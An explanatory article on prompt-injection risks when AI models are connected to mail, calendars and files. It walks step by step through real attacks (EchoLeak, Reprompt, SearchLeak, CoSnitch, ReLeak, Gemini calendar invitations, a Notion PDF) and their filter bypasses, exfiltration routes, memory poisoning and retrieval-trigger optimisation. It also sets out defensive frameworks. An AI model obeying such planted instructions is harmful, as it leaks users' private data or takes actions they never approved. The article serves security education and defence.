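# Giving language models access to email, calendars and private data: the security risks and trade-offs

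## What an assistant sees when it is connected to a mailbox and calendar

An AI assistant for email and scheduling is a large language model that can search a person's accounts and act in them. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all offer this. The user links an account once through a *connector*, which gives the assistant ongoing access. The user can then ask in ordinary language for a lost message or a free hour next week. All Claude users can use Anthropic's Google connectors to search and send mail. This access creates a security problem because a mailbox holds contracts, medical letters and password resets, and anyone who knows the address can add text to it by sending an email.

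A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a mailbox, it needs *tools*, which are functions it can call by writing a name and some arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function. The tools on Anthropic's *Gmail* page include search_threads, get_thread, create_draft, forward and send_message, and those on its *Google Calendar* page include search_events, suggest_time and create_event. The model's *context* is all the text it receives at one moment: instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the tools have returned.

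### Ana asks for a quote

Suppose Ana, who does the purchasing for a small manufacturer, asks her assistant to find a supplier's latest quote and propose a meeting. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such systems run. The context starts with the system instructions, which set out how the assistant should behave, and a description of each tool. Her request is added after these. The software sends the whole context to the model, which returns either an answer or a tool call, in this case probably a mail search for the supplier's name and the word "quote". The software runs the search under Ana's account, appends the results to the context and sends everything to the model again. The next calls might fetch the full text of three promising threads, a spreadsheet from a shared folder and then next week's calendar.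 Once the context contains a price and a free slot, the model writes a message to the supplier and a short summary for Ana.

Each round adds to the same context, so an email from the first search is normally still there when the model fills in the address of the outgoing message.

Products differ in the details. Microsoft's training material explains that Copilot's software gathers relevant mail, files and calendar entries before the model produces anything, a step called grounding, and may look up more afterwards. Access to work data is on by default for users with the add-on licence, so mailbox text can reach the model without Ana asking for a search. For the last step, sending, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, says ChatGPT will ask the user to confirm any write action in an outside service. But the least restrictive setting listed in OpenAI's help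 page, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, lets supported actions in eligible apps run without further confirmation.

The model never receives Ana's password. OpenAI also keeps the access tokens for connected accounts out of the prompt, which makes it much harder for anyone to extract them through the model. A tool call can still fetch whatever the token opens, including her mail. OpenAI and Microsoft also limit the assistant to data that the user could already open, so Ana can't read her director's mail through it. This limit does not narrow her own access, which is far wider than one quote and one meeting require. Agents often hold broader permissions than any single task needs, and *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, counts this among the main reasons why privacy is hard to enforce in them.

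By the time the message is ready, a good many people have written some part of the context.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System instructions | The assistant's provider, sometimes with additions from Ana's employer |
| Names and descriptions of the tools | The maker of each tool |
| The request | Ana |
| Notes kept from earlier conversations, if memory is on | The assistant, out of whatever it processed then |
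| Internal emails, shared files, most calendar entries | Ana's colleagues |
| The quote and the thread around it | The supplier's staff, and anyone whose words they pasted in |
| An unsolicited email that matches the search, or an unsolicited invitation | A stranger |
| Sender addresses, dates, message numbers | The mail service's software |
| Earlier tool calls and interim text | The model |

The stranger's row can appear even though Ana asked only about her supplier, because a mail search matches words and a stranger can choose the words in an email. Outsiders can also plant text in calendars. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* described an attack that put its instructions in the text of an event. An outsider can sometimes choose when the assistant runs, too, because OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks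 that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, with optional conditions on sender or subject.

Security researchers use the term *untrusted content* for any text in the model's context that someone other than the user or the operator could have written. The term covers the supplier's quote and the colleague's spreadsheet as well as the stranger's email. The spreadsheet counts even if Ana trusts her colleague completely, because neither she nor the provider controls what it contains.

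### One sequence, no enforced boundary

Providers use markers in the context to show where the system instructions, the user's messages, the model's own output and the tool results begin, and they train models to give the user's messages more authority than tool results. However, the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". A language model uses all the preceding tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to compute which one is likely to come next. Nothing in that computation enforces a rule such as "text from an email may inform the answer but may not cause a tool call".

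So to the extent that the labels work, they work as a learned habit. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the strength of that habit in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activations as it processed identical passages under different labels, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then took text in the style of user messages and labelled it as tool output, which is how a command inside an email would be labelled. If the model relied on the label, the classifier should have identified the text as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text was from the user and at most 20% that it was from a tool. This internal confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, those that registered as least user-like succeeded 2%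 of the time, compared with 70% for the most user-like.

The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep roles apart better. Even without that boundary, not every attack works. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested obeyed it in 0 to 2% of trials. The success rate rose to 56 to 70% when the hidden text imitated a more trusted part of the context. Ye and colleagues think the models had memorised what familiar attacks look like but had not learned to track where text comes from. That would explain why a model can do very well on a fixed test but fail against a person who keeps rewording the attack.

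A model can also be confused about where data came from. An email reaches it as a record with fields. The mail service fills in the sender, and whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body. Choi and colleagues showed that text in a field outsiders can write to can make a model treat part of that text as a separate record from a different source. On data in JSON, a common format for such records, this worked in 31 to 43% of attempts across six models. Ana's assistant could therefore attribute a stranger's price to the supplier while doing what she asked.

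### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed in the context so that the model acts on it as if it were a legitimate instruction. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a passage that OpenAI's GPT-3 was supposed to translate made it do something else. Willison (2022) proposed the term the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that the problem mattered because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string.

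Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that query databases. If a site builds its query by joining strings, it can end up running commands that a visitor typed into the username box. The fix is to send the command and the username to the database separately, so that it never interprets the username as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with similarly separate inputs for instructions and data, but in April 2023 he added a note to his post calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now warns against relying on the comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, argued that SQL injection can be fixed because databases already process commands and data differently. A language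 model only predicts the next token, without that distinction, so he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed in the same way.

Choi and colleagues put the definition in symbols. Let *I* be the legitimate instructions, *D*<sub>T</sub> the data that outsiders cannot alter, *D*<sub>U</sub> the data that they can, and *D*<sub>A</sub> the attacker's text, with ‖ for "joined to". An injection succeeds when

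$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \Vert D_A)) \;\approx\; \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert D_A,\,(D_T,\;D_U))$$

This means that when the attacker's text is in the body of an email, the model produces nearly the same output as it would if that text were among Ana's own instructions. The formula for the forged-record attack has the same left-hand side, but its right-hand side combines *D*<sub>A</sub> with *D*<sub>T</sub>, the trusted data.

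In early examples of prompt injection, the person typing was usually also the attacker, and the damage was mostly embarrassment for the developer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described *indirect* prompt injection, in which someone else plants the text in content that the model retrieves or receives, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is a user who did nothing unusual. They built a test assistant on GPT-4 that could search, read and send mail, consult an address book and keep notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the same email, as a computer worm does. They also made Microsoft's Bing Chat, then a public product, try to talk a user into revealing his name. The mail tools were mock-ups with prepared content, so the experiments showed that such attacks were possible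 but not how often they would succeed.

It also distinguishes prompt injection from *jailbreaking*, in which users persuade a model to break its rules. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as not their problem.

### The confused deputy

Computer security specialists called this general pattern the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the same directory held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination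 for debugging output. The customer had no right to write there, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the system, and had "no way to keep them apart". His solution was the *capability*, an object that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To have output written to a file, a customer must give the compiler a capability for that file, and customers have none for the billing records.

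Ana's assistant is in the compiler's position because it has her authority over the mailbox but takes in requests from people who lack that authority. David C accepts the comparison but doubts that the old remedy would work, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could rewrite the compiler to present the right permission with each request, but a language model has no reliable record of whose request a given output serves. David C therefore suggests estimating the stakes roughly by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

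### Three harms, four sources

The harm to Ana can be disclosure, an unwanted action or a falsified answer. *Disclosure* means that private data reaches someone who should not have it. Security people call moving data out this way *exfiltration*. The obvious route is an email with a rival's quote attached, but Lahjouji and Colaco list less noticeable ones, including search queries, the arguments of tool calls and notes in memory. In an *unwanted action*, the assistant changes something, for example by declining a meeting, deleting an event or sending a promise in Ana's name. A *falsified answer* needs no tool call. The assistant reports the wrong price, or leaves out the email that would have corrected it. Greshake and colleagues already included false summaries and hidden emails among their threats. This harm is hard to prevent by asking for confirmation, since there is no action for Ana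 to confirm.

The cause may be an *outsider*, such as the stranger with the well-worded email, or an *insider* who misuses legitimate access, such as a colleague who edits the shared spreadsheet or, by extension, the model itself. It may be a *tool or its supplier*, through malice or a breach. Tool makers write part of the model's context and also receive data. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may get relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has memory on, relevant memories. Anthropic tells users to connect only tools from developers they trust, because it cannot verify that the tools will work as intended. The cause may also be *plain error*. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when a user points it at an old version of a file, and OpenAI warns that a model's mistake during a write action can destroy data.

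Ana may not be able to tell these apart. If the summary gives last year's price, a stranger might have caused the error, or a colleague, or no one. The remedy depends on the source, because a filter for malicious text won't catch an honest mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, therefore recommends rules that block a forbidden action whether it results from an attacker, a model error or a misaligned aim. These rules apply to the assistant's actions, so they offer less protection against wrong answers.

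There are four competing views on how to handle the security risks. Willison tells users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward in one system, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the dominant approach in the field as making the model itself resist manipulation. The paper instead proposes treating the model as untrusted and having ordinary software outside it control what it may do and where data may flow. Others would manage the assistant as a company manages a privileged insider, with narrow access, close monitoring and a named person responsible for any remaining risk.

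## How an email or a calendar invitation can take over an assistant

In January 2025, the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for businesses, by sending them an email. The victim did not have to open the email or click on a link, but only had to ask Copilot a question at some point after the email arrived. This is called a *zero-click* attack because it needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs made the attack public in June under the name EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the team's own account.

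EchoLeak was the same kind of attack that Greshake and colleagues had carried out on a test assistant, but it worked on a product that thousands of companies used. It got past several defences that Microsoft had installed to stop such attacks.

### EchoLeak step by step

Suppose Ana's company was using Copilot in early 2025 and an outsider sent her an email, which could come from any address. The email was ordinary text without an attachment, so a spam or malware filter had little to catch. It then sat in her mailbox without any effect.

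A few days later, Ana asks Copilot how to apply for leave. Copilot searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds the best matches to the model's context. The attacker's long email has sections on many common office subjects, each containing the same instructions, so that one of them will match her question. No rule stopped Copilot from combining a stranger's email with internal documents to answer an internal question. In *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) count this as a failure of *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access its current task needs.

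Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop planted instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as though they were for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Business email is full of requests to send, compile or check something, so a filter can't simply block every email that contains instructions. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such a classifier hard to train.

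Once in the context, the instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. Copilot's access controls did not prevent this, because Copilot was reading only what Ana could read. The attacker could get anything in the context, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had just fetched, but not the rest of her mailbox in that exchange. The damage therefore depended partly on what she had been asking about.

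The attacker still needed a way to get the data out of the company. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note, but its answers could contain links. A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's server can record the whole address. If that text contains a password, whoever runs the server gets it as soon as someone opens the link. By June 2025, Willison had seen this type of leak in "a dozen different products".

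Microsoft therefore filtered external links out of Copilot's answers. However, Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with several ways to write a link, and the filter caught only some of them. Aim Labs used one that it missed. Ana would still have had to click the link. The filter had the same gap for images, so the team had Copilot write an image instead, which a browser fetches automatically.

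Copilot's web page had another defence, a *content security policy*, which listed the domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were, and some of these would fetch an outside address on request. Aim Labs first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams did not require an invitation. Ana's browser would request the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams would fetch it from the attacker's server, using the address that contained her data.

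Copilot normally shows which sources it has used, and a strange email among them might have made Ana suspicious, so the attacker also included an instruction not to refer to the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, she would have noticed at most a broken image.

Ravia knew of no customer who had been attacked, and says Microsoft confirmed this. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the data would have passed through its own Teams servers. The published work shows that the whole chain worked against the real product, but gives no success rate. Reddy and Gujral relied on public material and did not reproduce the attack, and their table of which defences would have stopped which step is theoretical.

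Ravia believed that no setting available to an administrator would have prevented the attack. His team sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to read its broader claims with some care. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft afterwards began to strip the overlooked kinds of links and images from incoming external content, and it reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Those options could also keep Copilot from seeing outside messages that someone like Ana needs it to read, such as her supplier's quote.

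### Getting the search to select the message

A planted email can do harm only if it enters the language model's context. An assistant that searches by meaning selects items using an *embedding model*, a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for the user's question, compares it with the vectors of the stored items and passes the closest few to the language model.

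Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, argue that earlier studies mostly skipped the step in which a search has to find the malicious text. In some, the user asked about the latest email and the malicious email was the latest. In others, the malicious text was the only relevant item in the collection. The team instead used 11 standard collections from search-engine research, including news, finance and scientific abstracts, the largest of which held 8.8 million documents. When they added a malicious text without special preparation and asked natural questions, the search never selected it. This makes sense because a question about travel expenses matches a company's many genuine documents on the subject better than it matches an instruction to copy a secret key.

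They overcame the barrier by dividing the planted text into two parts. The *attack fragment*, *D*<sub>adv</sub>, contains the instructions. In front of it goes a short *trigger fragment*, *x*, whose only purpose is to make the search select the whole. If *q* is the user's question and *E* is the embedding model, the attacker wants to make this score as high as possible:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\Vert\, D_{adv})\big)$$

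Here sim is cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the experiments the search returned the top five items, so the planted text had to score higher than all but four of the genuine documents. An outsider can't read the mailbox, so they don't know what score they need. Their best option is to maximize *f* within a fixed number of tokens.

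Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. Chang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, an established technique for searching large spaces by sampling. It starts by drawing random sequences of tokens, with every token equally likely at every position. The attacker sends each sequence, joined to the attack fragment, to the embedding model and computes its score. The highest-scoring fraction then determines the probabilities for the next round:

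$$p_i^{(t+1)}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{(t)}(v) + \alpha\,\hat{p}_i(v)$$

The new probability of token *v* at position *i* is a mixture of its old probability and its frequency, $\hat{p}_i(v)$, among the best sequences, and α sets how fast the probabilities change. After enough rounds, most samples score well. The attacker can do this without knowing the embedding model's internals, by sending it text and getting vectors back, a service that companies such as OpenAI sell. The paper proves that the method finds a trigger close to the best possible one if each token contributes separately to the score. Real embedding models process tokens in combination, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works in practice.

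With triggers as short as ten tokens, the search selected the planted text almost every time, across all 11 collections and eight embedding models. On OpenAI's embedding models, the attack cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question. Chang and colleagues also tested the full attack on a team of GPT-4o agents. A user asked for a summary of a routine subject that many genuine emails in the mailbox already covered. In about 80% of trials, a single planted email made the agents send out the user's SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other computers. The team also tried several defences at the retrieval step and got past them by adapting the attack.

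GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would carry out the instructions. The retrieval result is less likely to go out of date as chat models become more careful, because the embedding model, not the chat model, chooses what to retrieve.

The attacker needs to guess roughly what the victim will ask and to know which embedding model the product uses. Microsoft does not publish which model Copilot uses, and Ravia reports that the EchoLeak team considered tuning its text to an embedding model but could not for that reason. The team instead used the long email covering many subjects, which Copilot retrieved for questions on various topics, though the team did not measure how often. The email's section headings probably worked as crude triggers, which would explain why Copilot retrieved it despite the finding that unprepared text is never selected.

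For many requests to a mail assistant, an email also doesn't have to compete with other documents to be retrieved. "Summarize my recent emails", which Reddy and Gujral list as an ordinary use, brings in a stranger's email because it is recent. A question about this week's meetings, or an automatic task that runs on each new message, can also bring in a stranger's text without competition. The "latest email" test is therefore close to normal use for a personal assistant that prepares a morning summary, and the attacker needs no trigger. Chang and colleagues treat the test as unrealistic, which it is for a large company archive.

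### Four more attacks on Copilot

Between January and December 2026, researchers published four more attacks that could extract data from Microsoft's assistants. The method of getting into the assistants changed twice, but one of the methods for sending data out kept recurring.

*Reprompt* (2026), from the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that began with a link instead of an email. Microsoft lets a web address include a question for Copilot, which runs as soon as the page opens, as if the user had typed it. The link goes to Microsoft's real site, so checking the domain does not reveal the danger. The victim only had to click once and did not need to have connected any accounts.

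Copilot had safeguards against sending personal data to outside sites. It usually would not open a web address without a plausible reason, and it could remove sensitive text from the address first. Varonis found that this removal applied only to the first request. When the researchers had Copilot do everything twice, it deleted a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent the phrase on the second. They suspect that Microsoft limited the check for speed.

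The opening instruction revealed little about what the attacker wanted, because the rest came later from the attacker's server. Each time Copilot contacted the server, the server replied with another request, which could build on what Copilot had already disclosed. The researchers obtained the user's name and location and a summary of their last conversation this way. The exchange could continue after the user closed the Copilot tab. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and it was fixed on 13 January 2026. Varonis mentions no attacks on real users.

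At the time, Varonis said that business customers were not affected. By June 2026 it had found the same entry point in the search page of the business version. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that the team was surprised it worked there, given the extra protections business customers are supposed to have. Because Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, one click on a link could expose mail, calendar entries and shared files. The demonstration extracted only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain login codes.

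SearchLeak sent the data out inside the address of an image, as EchoLeak had. Microsoft now had a safeguard that wrapped Copilot's answer so that the browser would treat it as plain text and load nothing. But Copilot displays its answer while still producing it, and the safeguard wrapped the answer only at the end. By then the browser had already requested the image, which sent the data out. The list of permitted domains did not stop the request either, because it included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which can fetch an image from any address a user supplies. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and Taler reports no known victims.

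In both Reprompt and SearchLeak, the malicious text arrives in the place reserved for the user's request, so even a system that perfectly separated Ana's instructions from her email would treat that text as her instructions. A defence has to confirm that Ana wrote the request, or limit what the assistant can do with it.

The next attack could also persist across conversations. Varonis' *CoSnitch*, published in August 2026, describes another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, which the researchers found largely through Copilot's answers to questions about itself. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attack combined malicious web addresses with *memory poisoning*, which means planting instructions in the notes that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next.

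Memory poisoning can make an attack last longer. An instruction in an email affects only the conversations in which a search retrieves that email, and deleting the email removes it. An instruction in memory enters the context of later conversations as part of the assistant's own notes about the user. It can remain after the original link or message is gone, and the user may have no reason to connect odd behaviour with a link they clicked months earlier. To remove it, someone has to inspect the memory and recognise the entry. TechRadar reports that Varonis informed Microsoft of the problem in December 2025, that it was fixed in mid-August 2026, and that there was no evidence of abuse.

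On 3 December 2026, the team that had discovered EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, announced three zero-click attacks on the business version of Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Like EchoLeak, each started with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions blocked none of them. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

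One used an image that the browser loaded through Bing. SearchLeak had sent data out by essentially the same route, but it had required a click. Bing's domain was on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025, when his team was looking for a Microsoft service that would pass on a request. Microsoft closed the new Bing route on 15 November 2026, about five months after SearchLeak became public.

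Another attack used Copilot's newer ability to create files. Copilot wrote a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in its address, and saved it to the company's storage. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background, they contacted that address. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, says that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A safeguard that examines the answer on the screen would not detect the link.

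The remaining route went through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs that the model writes, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The interpreter is supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can use the same interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those agents.

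The Cato team used AI agents to help find these weaknesses. Under human direction, the agents wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. With agents, it takes less effort to keep revising an attack against a particular defence, and criminals can use them too. Cato knew of no affected customers when it published.

| Attack | Entry point | Mechanism after entry | Clicks | Time to fix |
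|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image loaded through Teams | 0 | About 4 months (January to May 2025) |
| Reprompt | Link to Copilot Personal | Repeated web requests, directed by the attacker's server | 1 | 4½ months (August 2025 to January 2026) |
| SearchLeak | Link to business search page | Image loaded through Bing before the safeguard took effect | 1 | Fixed by June 2026; Taler gives no report date |
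| CoSnitch | Link to Copilot Personal | Instructions stored in memory | 1 | About 8 months (December 2025 to August 2026) |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Image loaded through Bing | 0 | 12 to 16 weeks (to 15 November 2026) |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Link in a generated file, opened by Microsoft's servers | 0 | 12 to 15 weeks (to 11 November 2026) |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Network connection from the code sandbox | 0 | 4 to 7 weeks (to 17 September 2026) |

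The ReLeak intervals are ranges because Cato sent its three reports between 29 July and 20 August. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the date of each repair. Microsoft made the ReLeak repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and no way to get them sooner.

This record can be read in Microsoft's favour. Researchers found the flaws before attackers did, as far as anyone has reported, and Microsoft fixed all of them. The people who published the flaws work for security companies and had an incentive to choose their most impressive results, and none of them says how many attempts failed. A large product from a well-known company also attracts more of this research than a small one, so the list can't show that Copilot is less safe than its competitors.

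Still, the repairs were narrow. The link filter missed some forms of link, the check on web requests covered only the first request, and the wrapping of answers came too late to stop an image from loading. Each time, the attacker could get around the safeguard by finding a case it didn't cover, without changing how the model behaved. New features add more such cases. Copilot's file creation and code interpreter each gave ReLeak a way to get data out. Faisal quotes the Cato team's judgement that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The team blames the lack of a boundary between content and instructions.

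### Calendar invitations that act on the house

All the Copilot attacks above stole data. *Invitation Is All You Need*, an August 2025 study by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, showed that a similar method could make an assistant take actions. It demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The attacks started from things people receive every day, such as emails, shared documents and calendar invitations.

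A calendar invitation is a convenient way for an attacker to get instructions to an assistant. The attacker writes the event's title, and depending on the recipient's settings, the event can appear in the calendar before the recipient responds. When the recipient later asks Gemini what is on this week, Gemini reads the titles of the events, including any instructions the attacker put in one of them. Because the request covers the whole week, the attacker's event doesn't need to rank highly in a search.

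In some demonstrations, Gemini then produced abusive messages or deleted other calendar events. In others, the researchers used its access to Google Home to switch on a boiler and open window shutters. On a phone, Gemini could also open other apps and web addresses, which let the researchers start a video call that showed the victim on camera, find the victim's approximate location and send out information from email. One group of attacks planted instructions in Gemini's long-term memory, a year before CoSnitch did something similar to Copilot.

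The household attacks relied on a delay because Google's measures made it difficult for calendar text to trigger an unrelated tool straight away. The attackers therefore planted instructions for Gemini to wait until the user's next message, even a simple "thanks", before acting. The action then appeared to follow from what the user had typed, and Gemini, another confused deputy, used its control over the boiler on the attackers' behalf.

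The researchers had told Google about the flaws in February 2025, about six months before they published. Google introduced or extended several defences, including classifiers to detect planted instructions, stricter handling of suspicious web addresses and a request for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers rated most of the threats high or critical before these changes and considerably lower after them. Andy Wen, who managed security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws.

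## The case for never combining private data, outside content and a way to send

Every Copilot attack needed an attacker's text in the model's context, private data in the same context, and a way to send that data to the attacker. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. He advises avoiding it and makes no exception for systems with good filters.

### Why a 95% filter fails

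Willison makes the argument informally. With numbered premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A language model acts on instructions in the text it reads, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are.
2. Anyone who knows an email address can put text in front of the assistant that reads the mailbox.
3. No known filter stops every planted instruction, because there are endless ways to phrase one.
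4. An attacker can keep trying, on one person or on thousands.
5. Sooner or later, therefore, an instruction gets through. If the assistant can read private data and communicate outward, the attacker gets the data.
6. Without private data, untrusted content or a way out, this theft is impossible, however the model behaves.

The figure of 95% comes from companies that sell "guardrails", products meant to detect attacks. Willison says they often advertise catching about that share, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

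$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a filter that stops 95% of attempts, *p* is 0.05, so 20 emails give the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and 60 emails give a 95% chance. Against a filter that stops 99%, the attacker needs about 300 emails to reach 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. Resending a blocked message 300 times achieves nothing, while an attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the message can do better than the formula predicts.

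The Economist suggested in September 2025 that AI developers should work like Victorian engineers, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) agreed with much of the article but thought this approach wrong for security, because bad iron fails at random, whereas an attacker looks for the 1% of cases that the defence misses.

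The premise that models follow planted instructions has weakened the most since then. Willison (2026) reports a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and none extracted its secret. He accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but he still would not deploy a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage. His argument requires only that an attack can succeed, but whether preventing rare successes is worth the lost convenience depends on how rare they are.

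### Notion's agent

The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar case in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* in September 2025. Notion, an app for shared documents and databases, had just released agents that could work through a user's files and search the web. An attack on these agents, which Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* credits to Abi Raghuram, used a PDF with instructions in white text on a white background. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), the file looked like a customer feedback report, and the user only had to ask for a summary. The agent then collected client names and revenue from another file, put them into a web address and passed the address to its search tool.

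An administrator who checked only whether the agent could send email would have missed this way out.

Schneier's conclusion is broader than Willison's. He writes that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" and that everyone should think hard before deploying any agent that may encounter hostile input. He also says the three capabilities are basically the point of AI agents, which is the main problem with a rule against combining them.

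Notion improved its detection of planted instructions, began asking users before an agent opened a suspicious or model-generated link, and let administrators turn off agents' web access. Of these changes, only turning off web access removes part of the trifecta, and an agent can still send data out through any other channels it has.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

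- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts without the previous session's text in its context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have "another reliable means of validation".

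"Change state" means altering something, such as deleting an event or changing a file. The lethal trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't cover the planted calendar invitation that made Gemini switch on a boiler. The Rule of Two covers it because the invitation is untrustworthy input, the home controls are a sensitive system and switching on the boiler changes state. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of "change state" for this reason.

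However, Willison soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at the company, replied that property B covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without B can change things only in places such as an isolated test environment. His explanation makes the rule consistent, but a developer has to decide which systems matter before counting properties. For example, a calendar with no secrets in it still matters if Ana would miss a meeting because someone deleted an entry.

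### What Ana loses

Ana's assistant has all three properties as soon as she connects her mail. The table shows how removing one of them would affect her request for a quote and a meeting.

| Property removed | What the assistant can still do | What Ana loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Work with her own notes and the calendar entries she wrote | The supplier's quote, and nearly all her incoming mail |
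| Private data and sensitive systems | Research the supplier on the web | Any search of her mail, files or calendar |
| Sending and changing things | Find the quote, suggest a time and write the message for her to copy | Automatic sending and booking, live web search, and perhaps links and images in answers |

Without outside content, the assistant can't do what Ana asked, because an outsider wrote the quote. In Meta's own example, an assistant called Email-Bot can still read mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Ana could add the supplier to her trusted senders, but a trusted sender's message can contain text that someone else wrote. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy in which instructions hidden in a Word document made Copilot copy them into the next document it helped write. An honest colleague could therefore forward a stranger's instructions without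 ever seeing them.

Removing private data leaves her with little more than a web search, but it suits other work better. For example, Willison praised the "logged out mode" in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which has the agent act without the user's credentials.

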